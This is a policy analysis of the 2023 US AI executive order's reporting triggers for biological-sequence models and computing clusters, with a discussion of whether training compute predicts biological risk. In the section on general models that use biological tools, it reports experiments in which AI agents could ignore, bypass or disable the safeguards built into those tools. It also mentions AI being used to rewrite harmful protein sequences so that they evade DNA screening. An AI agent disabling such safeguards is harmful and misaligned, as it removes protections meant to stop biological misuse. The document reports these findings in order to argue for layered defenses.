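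| Measure | Proteins | Text | Proteins' share | Mostly biological? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1 billion | 100 million | 91% | Yes |
| Distinct tokens | 200 billion | 150 billion | 57% | Yes |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 40% | No |
| Bytes | 200 billion | 600 billion | 25% | No |

The share of training compute used on biological sequence data is probably the best measure of "primarily." The trigger is set in operations, and the clause concerns what a developer used to train the model, so it makes sense to count data twice if the model trained on it twice. Bytes are the worst measure, because compressing the files would change the answer without changing the model.

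Even the share of compute depends on how the developer represents the biological data. Three letters of DNA specify each amino acid in a protein. If the developer replaced the protein sequences with the DNA that encodes them, at one token per letter, there would be 600 billion tokens of biological data instead of 200 billion. Their share of the compute would rise from 40% to 67%, although they would describe the same proteins.

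The clause covers a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data and using" more than 10^23 operations. If the data was mainly biological, the operations spent on text also counted towards the total. The model in the original example would therefore not have stayed below the trigger just because the proteins account for less than half of 10^23 operations.

Models trained in stages are harder to classify. Llama-molinst-protein-7b is a version of the language model LLaMA-7B that its developers fine-tuned on instructions about the structure, function and activity of proteins. Epoch AI judged that it was not primarily a biological model, which makes sense if the original training counts along with the fine-tuning, but someone who looked only at the fine-tuning might disagree. Counting examples would not help much, since a single example can contain both an English instruction and a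 protein sequence. The model has only 7 billion parameters, so it was probably below the compute trigger anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that carried out the reporting requirement, later proposed a definition of training that covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal did not explain whether to judge the data from each training stage separately or together.

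### What "sequence data" leaves out

CSET lists DNA sequences, protein structures and chemical properties among the data behind biological AI tools. Only the DNA sequences are clearly sequence data.

A protein's structure, its three-dimensional shape, is a different kind of data from its sequence, and Epoch AI counts the two separately. When Epoch AI surveyed the field, the main database of experimentally determined structures had only about 213,000 entries, while AI systems had predicted nearly a billion more structures. AlphaFold 2 was trained on both sequences and structures, so classifying a much larger model of that type would have required deciding how to weigh the two.

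Small molecules, which include most medicines and many poisons, also fall outside the term. Chemists can write them as strings of characters, but those strings record atoms and bonds, not the order of units in DNA, RNA or a protein. Laboratory measurements, such as how tightly a protein binds to a drug, are not sequences either. Scientific text doesn't count even if it is about viruses, though a genome printed in an article presumably would.

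The narrow wording was probably deliberate. The drafters used a broader term, "biological data", in section 4.4. They also mentioned "omics", which they defined to include metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. Lawyers normally presume that different words in the same document mean different things. The drafters may have chosen sequences because the largest biological models learn from them. Epoch AI considered protein language models more relevant to the order because it found that they had benefited greatly from more compute.

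In another respect the term is very broad, because it does not distinguish between organisms. A model trained on plant proteins would have counted the same as one trained on viral sequences. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, 97% of entries come from organisms made of cells and only 2% from viruses.

### Mixed models

Epoch AI pointed out that the biological trigger can miss a model trained on a lot of biological data if most of its training data is text. Galactica, for example, was trained mostly on text using more than 10^23 operations. Its data also included sequences from UniProt and RefSeq, two large biological databases, but Epoch AI concluded that the trigger probably did not cover it.

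A larger model could include far more. Epoch AI considered a model trained with 10^25 operations, for which around ten trillion tokens would be typical. It estimated that there were about 7 billion known protein sequences and took their average length as 200 amino acids, close to the average in xTrimoPGLM-100B's training data. At one token per amino acid:

7 billion sequences × 200 amino acids = 1.4 trillion tokens

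Therefore, even if the model trained on every known protein sequence, those sequences would make up only 14% of its data. To make them a majority of the ten trillion tokens, the developer would have to repeat the whole collection nearly four times.

Training on those proteins would take 14% of 10^25 operations, or 1.4 × 10^24. That is more than twice the entire training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B and 14 times the biological trigger. The order would still have treated the model as a general one, and the model's total compute was only a tenth of the general trigger.

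Epoch AI's calculation works for proteins but not for DNA, because much more DNA sequence data exists. At one token per letter, Evo 2's 9 trillion letters of DNA would make up 90% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

It is less clear how much the gap mattered. Epoch AI thought mixed models might match or exceed smaller, purely biological models that were subject to reporting, but it did not test this. A model trained mostly on text may learn less from its protein data than a specialised one would.

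Removing the word "primarily" could have extended the biological trigger to most large language models. Training GPT-3 already took more than 10^23 operations, and the web text used to train chatbots probably includes some DNA or protein sequences. A better rule would have counted only the operations spent on biological sequences. It would have covered the model trained on every known protein, but not chatbots whose training data included only a few.

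### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Section 4.2(a) put the duty to report models on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) defines these models by five features:

- Their developers train them on "broad data".
- They generally learn by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the training data from other parts, without labels supplied by people.
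- They have "at least tens of billions of parameters".
- They are applicable "across a wide range of contexts".
- They perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

A small model built to predict one property of proteins from labelled examples could fail every part of this definition. The models trained with more than 10^23 operations come closer to meeting it. xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN have between 28 billion and 100 billion parameters, and protein and DNA language models normally learn by self-supervision. But a protein model could reach the trigger with only 12 billion parameters, which is not really "tens of billions".

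Breadth is a bigger obstacle. Evo 2 was trained on DNA from every major branch of life and can help with many biological problems, so it is broad for a biological model, but it can't write software or summarize a contract. A commentator for CNAS took "dual-use foundation models" to mean highly capable, general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which would exclude any model trained only on biological sequences.

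The serious-risk requirement is hard to apply to any new model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, but can estimate its compute beforehand. The order's example of biological danger is also about helping non-experts, which fits a chatbot better than a design tool. Because this is only an example, a model that made experts more dangerous could still have met the definition.

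Section 4.2(b) may have extended the duty to biological models by naming them, whether or not they met this definition. Alternatively, a model may have had to both meet the definition and exceed the biological trigger.

The wording of section 4.2(b) favours the view that it extended the duty. Its interim triggers covered "any model" above either threshold, without repeating the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k). Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, call the section a second definition, a placeholder that replaces the subjective criteria in section 3(k) with objective ones. For general models, they consider the compute threshold necessary and sufficient. They do not discuss narrow biological models, but the same reasoning should apply because both triggers are in the same sentence. Heim and Koessler also treat the biological trigger as one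 that a model could meet on compute and data alone.

Other lawyers described a two-part test. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), wrote that the duty was limited to models that present a "serious risk" and "also meet" the technical requirements in section 4.2(b). Covington found the definition ambiguous and thought companies would probably need government guidance on how it would apply. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* likewise describes the duty as one for developers of dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(a) partly supports this view, because it demands information about the training, weights and testing of "dual-use foundation models". On this reading, a company with only a narrow protein model could have argued that it had nothing to report.

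In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), Ranjit Singh describes the order as having two layers, a definition based on dangerous capabilities and triggers based on compute. Singh says that smaller or domain-specific systems typically fell outside this structure, but also that the order directed the Commerce Department to monitor models trained primarily on biological sequence data. These statements seem to conflict, because nearly all such models are domain-specific.

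If a model had to pass both tests, the biological trigger would have covered almost no models, because a model would have had to learn mostly from sequences and still be broad enough to resemble GPT-4. The hypothetical model of proteins and scientific text might have come close if its data counted as mainly biological and it turned out to be dangerous. ESM3, otherwise the clearest case of a reportable model, would probably have been exempt.

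That result is a good reason to prefer the view that section 4.2(b) extended the duty. Lawyers generally avoid readings that leave a provision with almost no effect, and the drafters chose to give biological models their own threshold. The word "potential" in section 4.2(a) also supports this view, because it allows compute to serve as a warning sign before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. But the drafters did not write that biological models were covered regardless of the definition, which they could easily have done.

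The choice makes little difference for general models, since any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is almost certainly large and broad. That may be why neither Covington nor Bullock and colleagues pursued the question.

BIS did not settle it either. The introduction to its proposal in the Federal Register says that the reporting requirements were for dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions", which suggests that a model had to meet both the definition and the conditions. But the proposed regulation applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, which suggests that compute alone was enough. BIS left biological models for a separate survey, so it evidently thought that their trigger covered some models. It described them as models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", again without defining the phrase.

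## Does training compute show how dangerous a biological model is?

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold for a particular field makes sense only if extra training compute reliably makes models in that field more capable, and therefore riskier, and if the developers above the threshold are few enough for officials to oversee. They were unsure that biology met either condition. Later research mostly supports their doubt about capability. More compute improves biological models at some tasks but not others, and most of the biological tools that worry specialists were probably below the biological trigger of 10^23 operations.

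Heim and Koessler had more doubts about a compute threshold for specialised tools, such as AlphaFold 2, than for broader language models of biology, such as ESM3. A specialised tool does one job, and the quality of its data matters much more than its compute. It is also cheap enough to train that the number of developers becomes a problem. They thought a threshold could make sense for the language models, despite the shortage of research on scaling.

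The order made no such distinction, but its biological trigger had much the same effect. All four models known to have exceeded it are language models of proteins or DNA.

### Do larger models do better?

Compute is a useful guide to general language models because of scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used in training and the model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts missing pieces of data. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. For the same argument to hold for a biological model, more compute must lower the loss, lower loss must make the model better at biology, and the improvement must include abilities someone could misuse.

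There is good evidence that more training compute lowers a model's loss. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports scaling laws for ProGen3, a family of protein language models, and their use in training a model with 46 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion amino acids. The training would have taken 4.1 × 10^23 operations if the model had used every parameter for every token. Because the model is sparse and uses only some of its parameters for each token, the true figure is lower and could be on either side of the biological trigger.

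*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) reports less room for improvement. In its experiments, training reached a plateau regardless of model or dataset size. Models that went through the data once and stopped at the plateau did about as well on unseen proteins as larger models trained with far more compute. The paper concludes that the scaling laws of ordinary language models do not apply to proteins. However, it did not test the models on practical tasks, and experiments with larger models and datasets were still planned.

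Whether a lower loss makes the model better at biology depends on the task. It seems to help with predicting a protein's shape. In May 2026, the Californian research organization Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model, and ESMFold2, which uses ESMC's internal descriptions of proteins to predict their shapes (Biohub, 2026). According to *A World Model of Protein Biology*, which restates Biohub's account, ESMC learned from about 2.8 billion sequences, and a scaling law relates training compute to how accurately its internal descriptions capture biology. Scientific American reported Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 surpasses AlphaFold 3. Biohub has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check it because the model is fully open.

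Similar evidence was available when the order was new. Epoch AI reported in its January 2024 survey that xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained with nearly seven times as much compute as Meta's ESM2-15B, outperformed it on most benchmark tasks. The two models also differed in design and training data, so compute may not explain all of the improvement.

### Where larger models do worse

Larger models do not do better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The usual test is ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments in which biologists made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, studied 154 of these experiments. They found, or cite earlier work that found, the same pattern in three families of models:

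| Family | Better at predicting mutations | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million parameters | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

The 100-billion-parameter version of xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological trigger. A model with 3 billion parameters would need to train on about 5.6 trillion amino acids to reach 10^23 operations, several times more than any of these developers report using. So the trigger would almost certainly have covered only the model that did worse on this task.

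Hou and colleagues have a convincing explanation. A protein language model gives each possible amino acid at each position a probability. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probability of the mutated protein with that of the natural one:

score = log(probability of mutant) − log(probability of natural protein)

A score near zero means the mutation is probably harmless, and a very negative score means it probably damages the protein. A model can't separate harmful mutations from harmless ones if it has learned nothing or if it is completely certain of the natural amino acid. In the first case, it gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, so every mutation scores zero. In the second, it gives every other amino acid a probability of zero, so every mutation appears severely damaging.

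Training rewards a model for predicting natural proteins, and larger models do this better, but past a certain point their predictions become overconfident. The ESM2 models did best on proteins for which they gave the natural amino acid a probability of roughly 0.3. Models of all sizes did about equally well near that value, and the 650-million-parameter model did best overall because more of its predictions were close to it.

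For PTEN, one of the most studied human proteins, a mid-sized ESM2 model predicted the effects of mutations better than the smallest and largest models did. In experiments, about a fifth of PTEN's mutations were harmful. The smallest model, with 8 million parameters, scored most mutations close to zero, while the largest, with 15 billion, scored most as very harmful. For both, the correlation between the scores and the measured effects was below 0.3. The mid-sized model, with 150 million parameters, reached 0.55 for effects on cell growth and 0.46 for effects on the protein's stability.

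More data does not help predictably either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested models trained on successive versions of a public protein database, from 2011 to 2024, on the ProteinGym benchmark. It did not find the steady improvement that a scaling law would predict. The paper concludes that the field has not yet run out of useful data. That is possible, but the result could also mean that the benchmark rewards something other than what the models are learning. The preprint *Protein Language Models* argues that a larger model learns a database more thoroughly, but that this helps only if the database represents well which proteins work and which do not.

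Evo 2, the biological model with the most known training compute, has ranked near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard. The top models combine sequences with protein structures and comparisons between related proteins, and some of these models are small and simple. The comparison is a little unfair to Evo 2, because ProteinGym tests only proteins and Evo 2 was trained on whole genomes, including the large parts that do not encode proteins.

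ProteinGym's overall score is also crude. Carlin, a blogger who admires ProteinGym, objects to averaging all its experiments into a single number when they measure things as different as binding, growth and the speed of chemical reactions. A model with a mediocre average could still be excellent at one of them, perhaps a dangerous one. This weakens the case that large models are worse overall, but compute is still a poor guide to danger because someone would have to find out which tasks a given model is good at.

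Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. The podcast Latent Space reported evidence that ESMFold2 designs better proteins when users run it with more compute, based on tests on five cancer and immunology targets. A user willing to run a model for longer can therefore get better results than its training compute would suggest.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is the best-known example of a very capable biological model trained with little compute. It predicts protein shapes so well that the work behind it earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, yet its training used far fewer than 10^23 operations.

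AlphaFold's success depended on unusually good data. It learned from the structures of about 200,000 different proteins in the Protein Data Bank, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Biologists had determined those structures by experiment, and the database was standardized, carefully checked and open to everyone. The National Academies conclude that good data is the "leading indicator" of a new AI capability in biology. On this view, officials who want early warning should watch for new datasets rather than large training runs.

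AlphaFold 2 shows that a model trained with little compute can still be capable. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes far more than predicting a protein's shape.

### The tools that assessors rated most concerning

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* is the study that section 4.4 of the order had told the Department of Defense to commission. It came out in March 2025, as Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, announced, two months after Trump revoked the order. Its committee looked at three harmful uses of biological tools and found that the tools were least able to help with the worst of them:

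- **Designing toxins and other simple molecules.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local and not cause an epidemic.
- **Making existing pathogens more dangerous.** Tools might predict a few relevant features, but there was too little data and the biology was too complicated for them to do much more.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

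In all three cases, someone would still have to make the design in a laboratory, and the tools did not necessarily make that easier.

The committee's finding about new viruses soon needed qualifying. Within months, researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from some of them in the laboratory. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) counts 16 new viruses, several more infectious than the natural ones that served as templates. Viruses of bacteria do not infect people and are comparatively simple, so this is still well short of what the committee feared most. But the developments that the committee said should prompt a new risk assessment include a model that could predictably generate new viruses able to replicate.

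In 2025, RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated individual tools instead (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They collected 1,131 tools, 890 from a search of the scientific literature and the rest from experts and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 for full assessment across eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The final score combined what a tool could contribute to misuse with how mature and easily available it was.

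RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that assessors rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", their highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. A Red rating does not prove that a tool is dangerous, but Zakaria recommends examining the priority tools in greater depth, with direct tests.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the assessors did not publish the names of the tools they rated, so nobody outside the project can look up each tool's compute. But at most three of the 13 Red tools were above the biological trigger of 10^23 operations, unless the Red tools included large models that Epoch AI had missed. When the index came out in September 2025, only three mainly biological models were known to have passed that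 level: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2.

The true number above the trigger may well be smaller than three. Several of the eight categories consist mostly of specialised tools, and Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute. Two of the categories, designing small molecules and planning experiments, have little to do with sequence data, so many of those tools would not have met the order's data requirement, however much compute they used.

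Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pathogen escape immunity. This is a special case of predicting the effects of mutations, a task at which protein models stop improving beyond a certain size. The ProteinGym results cover proteins in general, so they do not establish how compute affects this particular ability, but they are a reason not to assume that the largest models would be the most worrying.

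Halstead had expected something like this in 2024. Chatbots are built in roughly the same way to do roughly the same things, so it makes sense to rank them by compute. Biological tools vary widely in what they do, so a small model for one job may be more dangerous than a large model for another.

A lower trigger would have covered more of the worrying tools, but officials would also have had to oversee the developers of many harmless ones, which conflicts with Heim and Koessler's other condition.

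### Controls on data

If data matters more than compute, governments could restrict the most sensitive data instead. Jassi Pannu and other researchers proposed this in early 2026. They would sort pathogen data into five levels and control access to the highest, mainly new data that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Most biological data would stay open. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously.

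Two of the largest biological models offer some evidence that leaving viruses out of the training data could make a model less dangerous. ESM3's developers trained a version without viral proteins, and it did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, with a similar effect. Both teams weakened the model in one area without using less compute, so the training compute total would not have shown the difference.

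The National Academies committee was sceptical of restricting data, even though it regarded data as the best warning sign. It argued that nobody can tell in advance which data will teach a model something harmful, so developers would have to leave out large amounts of it, and their models would lose useful abilities such as checking that a modified virus used in a vaccine is safe. The proposal for five levels partly avoids this problem because it covers a narrow class of mostly new data. But Pannu conceded to Axios that there was no expert guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so developers who want to be careful have to guess.

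Filtering is also easy to undo when the missing data is public, because someone else can download an open model and fine-tune it on what its developers left out. That takes little compute, so a compute threshold would be unlikely to cover it either. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that general AI systems may increasingly help people restore abilities that developers removed in this way. Controls on access to data that is not yet public would be harder to get around, but they would be hardest to maintain during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data quickly.

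### Capability tests and lists of tools

Testing a model is the most direct way to learn whether it is dangerous, but tests of design tools can themselves be dangerous and expensive. In *Bio x AI*, a set of proposals that the Federation of American Scientists collected soon after the order, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose found little progress on tests for biological tools and no public evidence that anyone had red-teamed one. They proposed a federal programme to develop such tests, with about $2 million a year for the programme and $10 million a year for a secure place to run them.

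Moulange and Rose also described the capabilities as "entirely dual-use". A tool that can help researchers improve a vaccine can very likely help someone defeat it. A test can measure how well a tool does this, but a tool that scored high would be equally useful to vaccine developers.

Halstead suggested that governments start with a safer method, in which officials list dangerous capabilities and then search the published literature for signs that existing tools have them. They would not run experiments or create new dangerous knowledge, although Halstead would still keep the results confidential. The index of 57 tools takes a similar approach. But officials can review a tool this way only after someone has published it, and by then it may be impossible to withdraw. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that it would be better to assess risk before developers build a model, so that they can add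 safeguards from the start or decide not to build it.

A government could also regulate by type of tool, for example by requiring reports on any model that predicts the properties of pathogens, however much compute its training used. Such a rule would cover small tools, and developers would usually know before training whether it applied to them. But Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss tools at their boundaries, which are blurring. RAND's answer is to keep updating the index, using automated searches for new tools and a calculator that lets developers assess their own.

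Oliver Crook, in the same FAS collection, preferred self-reporting to a compute threshold. Developers would fill in a checklist about a model's size, compute, data, intended use and known risks, and a committee at their institution would review it. To limit the work, the committees would consider only models that met the order's specifications, which included a compute threshold, or that already counted as research of concern under existing biosecurity policy.

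### Screening DNA orders

A digital design for a pathogen or toxin can cause harm only after someone makes it. Most people who want custom DNA order it from a company, which can screen both the order and the customer. This screening works regardless of which model, if any, produced the design. The National Academies committee called it an important checkpoint, and Halstead wanted governments to make it mandatory.

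The order partly did this by requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. CSET expected this to cover most biological research in the United States, but not a lone attacker without federal funding. CSET also asked whether the rules would cover benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

AI can also weaken screening. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that DNA companies' screening software failed to recognize them, which led to improvements in the software. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded software detected some such sequences, but not all. Screening doesn't identify which models are dangerous, so it would not have replaced the biological trigger, but it makes mistakes in setting the trigger less harmful.

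### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call training compute a crude proxy for risk. They recommend using it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. More precise measures, such as capability tests, would then determine what the developer has to do.

Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. Developers know roughly how much they will use before there is a model to test, and an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure. The threshold is also hard to evade, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. And since compute costs money, the threshold spares small developers, who can least afford the paperwork.

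These advantages are real, and the order used compute in roughly this way, since crossing a trigger created only a duty to report. But Heim and Koessler made the argument for general models, the largest of which are usually the most capable. Flagging a harmless model is a minor fault in a first filter, because officials can examine the model and move on. Missing a dangerous one is much worse, because officials never examine it. If at least ten of the 13 Red tools were below 10^23 operations, the biological trigger had this second fault. The point about evasion also fails for mutation prediction, where a developer who used less compute might get a better model.

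Developers know what data they will train on, as well as how much compute they will use, before they start. The order already relied on this by setting a separate trigger for models trained primarily on biological data. Another filter could have covered models whose training data included the most sensitive information about pathogens. It would have been harder to write, because the drafters would have had to define that information, but it would have been closer to what makes a biological model worrying.

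### General models that use biological tools

When Biden signed the order, it was doubtful whether chatbots increased the risk of biological attacks. A RAND study published in January 2024 found that the language models of the time made no measurable difference to that risk. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their newest models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. By September, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, described leading American models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way.

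Only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific review. Developers of general models can refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts, but nobody can do this for a tool that people download and run themselves.

More recent concern is about general AI systems operating biological tools. These tools are hard to use because a user has to pick the right one, prepare the inputs, often write some code, and interpret the results. Halstead wrote in 2024 that general AI systems might eventually do all this for a novice but were not yet good enough. An AI agent is a general model that can carry out a series of steps on its own, using other software. By June 2026, RAND researchers had found that agents could already do the early parts of the work, choosing and operating several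 biological tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

An agent can be dangerous in this way without advancing biology, simply by reducing the expertise needed to use existing tools. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise considers the most immediate risk to be that language models combined with open biological tools will lower barriers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that agents might also help experts do more harm, a danger that Sandbrink associated mainly with design tools. The Forum's members build the general models in question, so they are warning about their own products.

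Safeguards built into individual biological tools may not help much. In another RAND experiment that the Frontier Model Forum cites, agents could ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum therefore recommends several layers of protection, including limits on what agents may do, records of which tools they use, human review of risky work and screening of DNA orders. RAND's August 2026 plan, which Axios reported, has nine strategies aimed at the different kinds of people who might misuse AI.

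Specialised models still matter, since an agent can only use the abilities that its tools have. But agents make a biological model's training compute an even weaker guide to how dangerous it is. A small, open tool that only a specialist could operate in 2023 may be usable by many more people in 2026, although its training compute has not changed. The order's triggers applied to one model at a time, so a general model below 10^26 operations and a biological tool below 10^23 would both have gone unreported, however capable they were together.

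## Why did the order count computing clusters as well as models?

The cluster trigger depended only on owning a cluster, whereas the biological and general triggers depended on how a developer used computers. The order probably included the cluster trigger because a large cluster has to exist before anyone can train a large model, and it often belongs to a different company from the one doing the training.

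The order does not explain why it counted clusters as well as models, and no official is known to have said why the cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second. The closest thing to an official reason is the very general aim of a rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 to carry out the reporting duty. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, that aim was to protect national security by collecting data on models and computing resources that might affect it. The more detailed reasons come from researchers who favoured oversight of computing power.

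### What officials could learn from hardware

One of these researchers was Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology policy at the White House. Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee that the life of an AI system begins with "large concentrations of AI hardware", followed by training and release. He wanted oversight at all three stages, partly because nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published all of it online.

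A company has to buy chips, find a building and arrange power before it can start a large training run. Reports on clusters could therefore have shown officials where such runs would soon be possible. The duty to report models also covered planned training, so the two duties overlapped. But a company can change its plans or describe them vaguely, whereas an inspector can count the chips in a building.

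Chips are also harder to hide than the other inputs to an AI model. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, while a large cluster needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, draw up to 35 megawatts before cooling. They suggest that governments could use satellite images to estimate other countries' capacity. They admit that this might not work well, since most large data centres contain general-purpose computers, and a determined government could put its AI chips underground at extra cost. An American company trying to evade the order would have found it harder to hide a cluster, because its suppliers and electricity company would have known about it.

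The cluster trigger also covered owners who trained no models themselves. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, and a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. At a June 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi said that Google and Microsoft were investing heavily in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investor's computers. He gave OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. Under the order, a developer in this position had to report its model, and the owner had to report the cluster.

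With both kinds of report, officials could have checked one against the other. A cluster's capacity limits how much training it can do:

maximum training compute = capacity × utilisation × time

At 30% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the trigger could perform about 9.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough to train nine models at the general trigger. Officials would have had reason to ask questions if owners had reported several such clusters but no developer had reported a model, or if a developer had reported a training run too large for any known cluster to have completed in the time.

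This use of the reports as a check is an inference, since no official is known to have described it. The check would also have been loose, because owners use much of their capacity to run finished models for customers, and the order did not ask them how much.

### Owning a cluster and using it

Sastry and colleagues thought the duty to report clusters would let the government see more of the industry. They also identified its main weakness, which is that knowing who owns a cluster and where it is reveals little about what people are doing with it. The owner of a cluster used to train a dangerous model could have sent the government the same report as the owner of one used to run a chatbot.

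The main proposed remedy is for cloud companies to identify their customers and report large uses of computing power. Cloud companies already have some of this information because they often bill by the chip-hour. A company can't tell from these records what a customer's model does, but it can rule out a very large training run by a customer who has used only a few chips.

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, suggested going further at the June 2023 hearing by requiring any cloud company with a federal contract to make its customers test their AI systems for safety, even customers who did no work for the government. He compared this to the way federal rules on human research subjects extend to an organization's research partners.

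Observers can also learn something from a cluster's behaviour. Clusters that run finished models need constant internet traffic to serve their users, while clusters used for training usually read data stored nearby. But a chip receives only a long series of very simple instructions, so it is hard to work out what a model is for, and close monitoring could expose customers' private data. Sastry and colleagues hoped that developers could eventually use cryptography to prove what they had run without revealing the details, but in early 2024 this still needed a lot of research.

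The order adopted only a small part of this programme, by telling the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. For domestic customers, officials had to rely on the developers' own reports.

So cluster reports could not have replaced reports on models. They still had some value, because they required very little from cluster owners and officials could have used them to identify which owners to approach if they had a concern. They would have been much less useful for a training run that needed only a small part of a cluster, or for one on a cluster too small to report.

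### From 1,000 chips to 50,000

In April 2023, six months before the order, Matheny recommended to a Senate armed services subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Biden later used the same law. Matheny's examples of "large" were clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs with more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

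The testimony does not define bit operations. The usual method is to multiply the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers involved. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, 10^27 bit operations would be about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations.

Two months later, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), written testimony for the House hearing, kept the figure of 1,000 chips but changed the one for training runs to 10^26 operations. It is the earliest of the RAND testimonies to contain the number that became the general trigger. When Matheny summarized the proposal aloud, he kept the 10^26 figure but referred only to "very large AI computing clusters" instead of giving a chip count.

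In September, Alstott also gave 10^26 operations as a possible threshold for security requirements, but raised the example for clusters to more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the cluster threshold higher still, at 10^20 operations per second, which Tim Fist estimated in the CNAS commentary to be equivalent to around 50,000 of the best AI chips then available. That was about fifty times the April figure, and nobody has publicly explained the increase.

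There is no public count of clusters by size in 2023, so it is impossible to say how many owners each figure would have covered. Three training runs give some idea:

- **xTrimoPGLM-100B** used 768 chips, too few for any of the thresholds.
- **Evo 2** used 2,048 chips, enough for Matheny's threshold but not for Alstott's or the order's.
- **GPT-4** probably used about a third of the capacity in the order's trigger, according to Fist. That is equivalent to about 17,000 of the chips in his estimate, enough for both RAND thresholds but not for the order's.

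These are the chips each developer used, or their equivalent. If the chips belonged to a larger cluster, the cluster's owner might have had to report it anyway.

Matheny's figure would therefore have covered clusters far smaller than those used for the leading chatbots. Alstott's figure was closer to the leading systems of the day, and the order's was above them. Officials said they had set the general trigger to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. They may have intended the same for clusters, and Fist described the definition as capturing facilities that would be useful for training future models.

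The order also changed the unit from chips to operations per second. This was an improvement because chips differ greatly in speed. An H100 is about three times as fast as the older A100, but each adds one to a chip count. The change also meant that the threshold would become stricter as chips got faster, because owners would need fewer of them to reach it. A threshold of 10,000 chips would have become more lenient, because the same number of chips would make a more powerful cluster.

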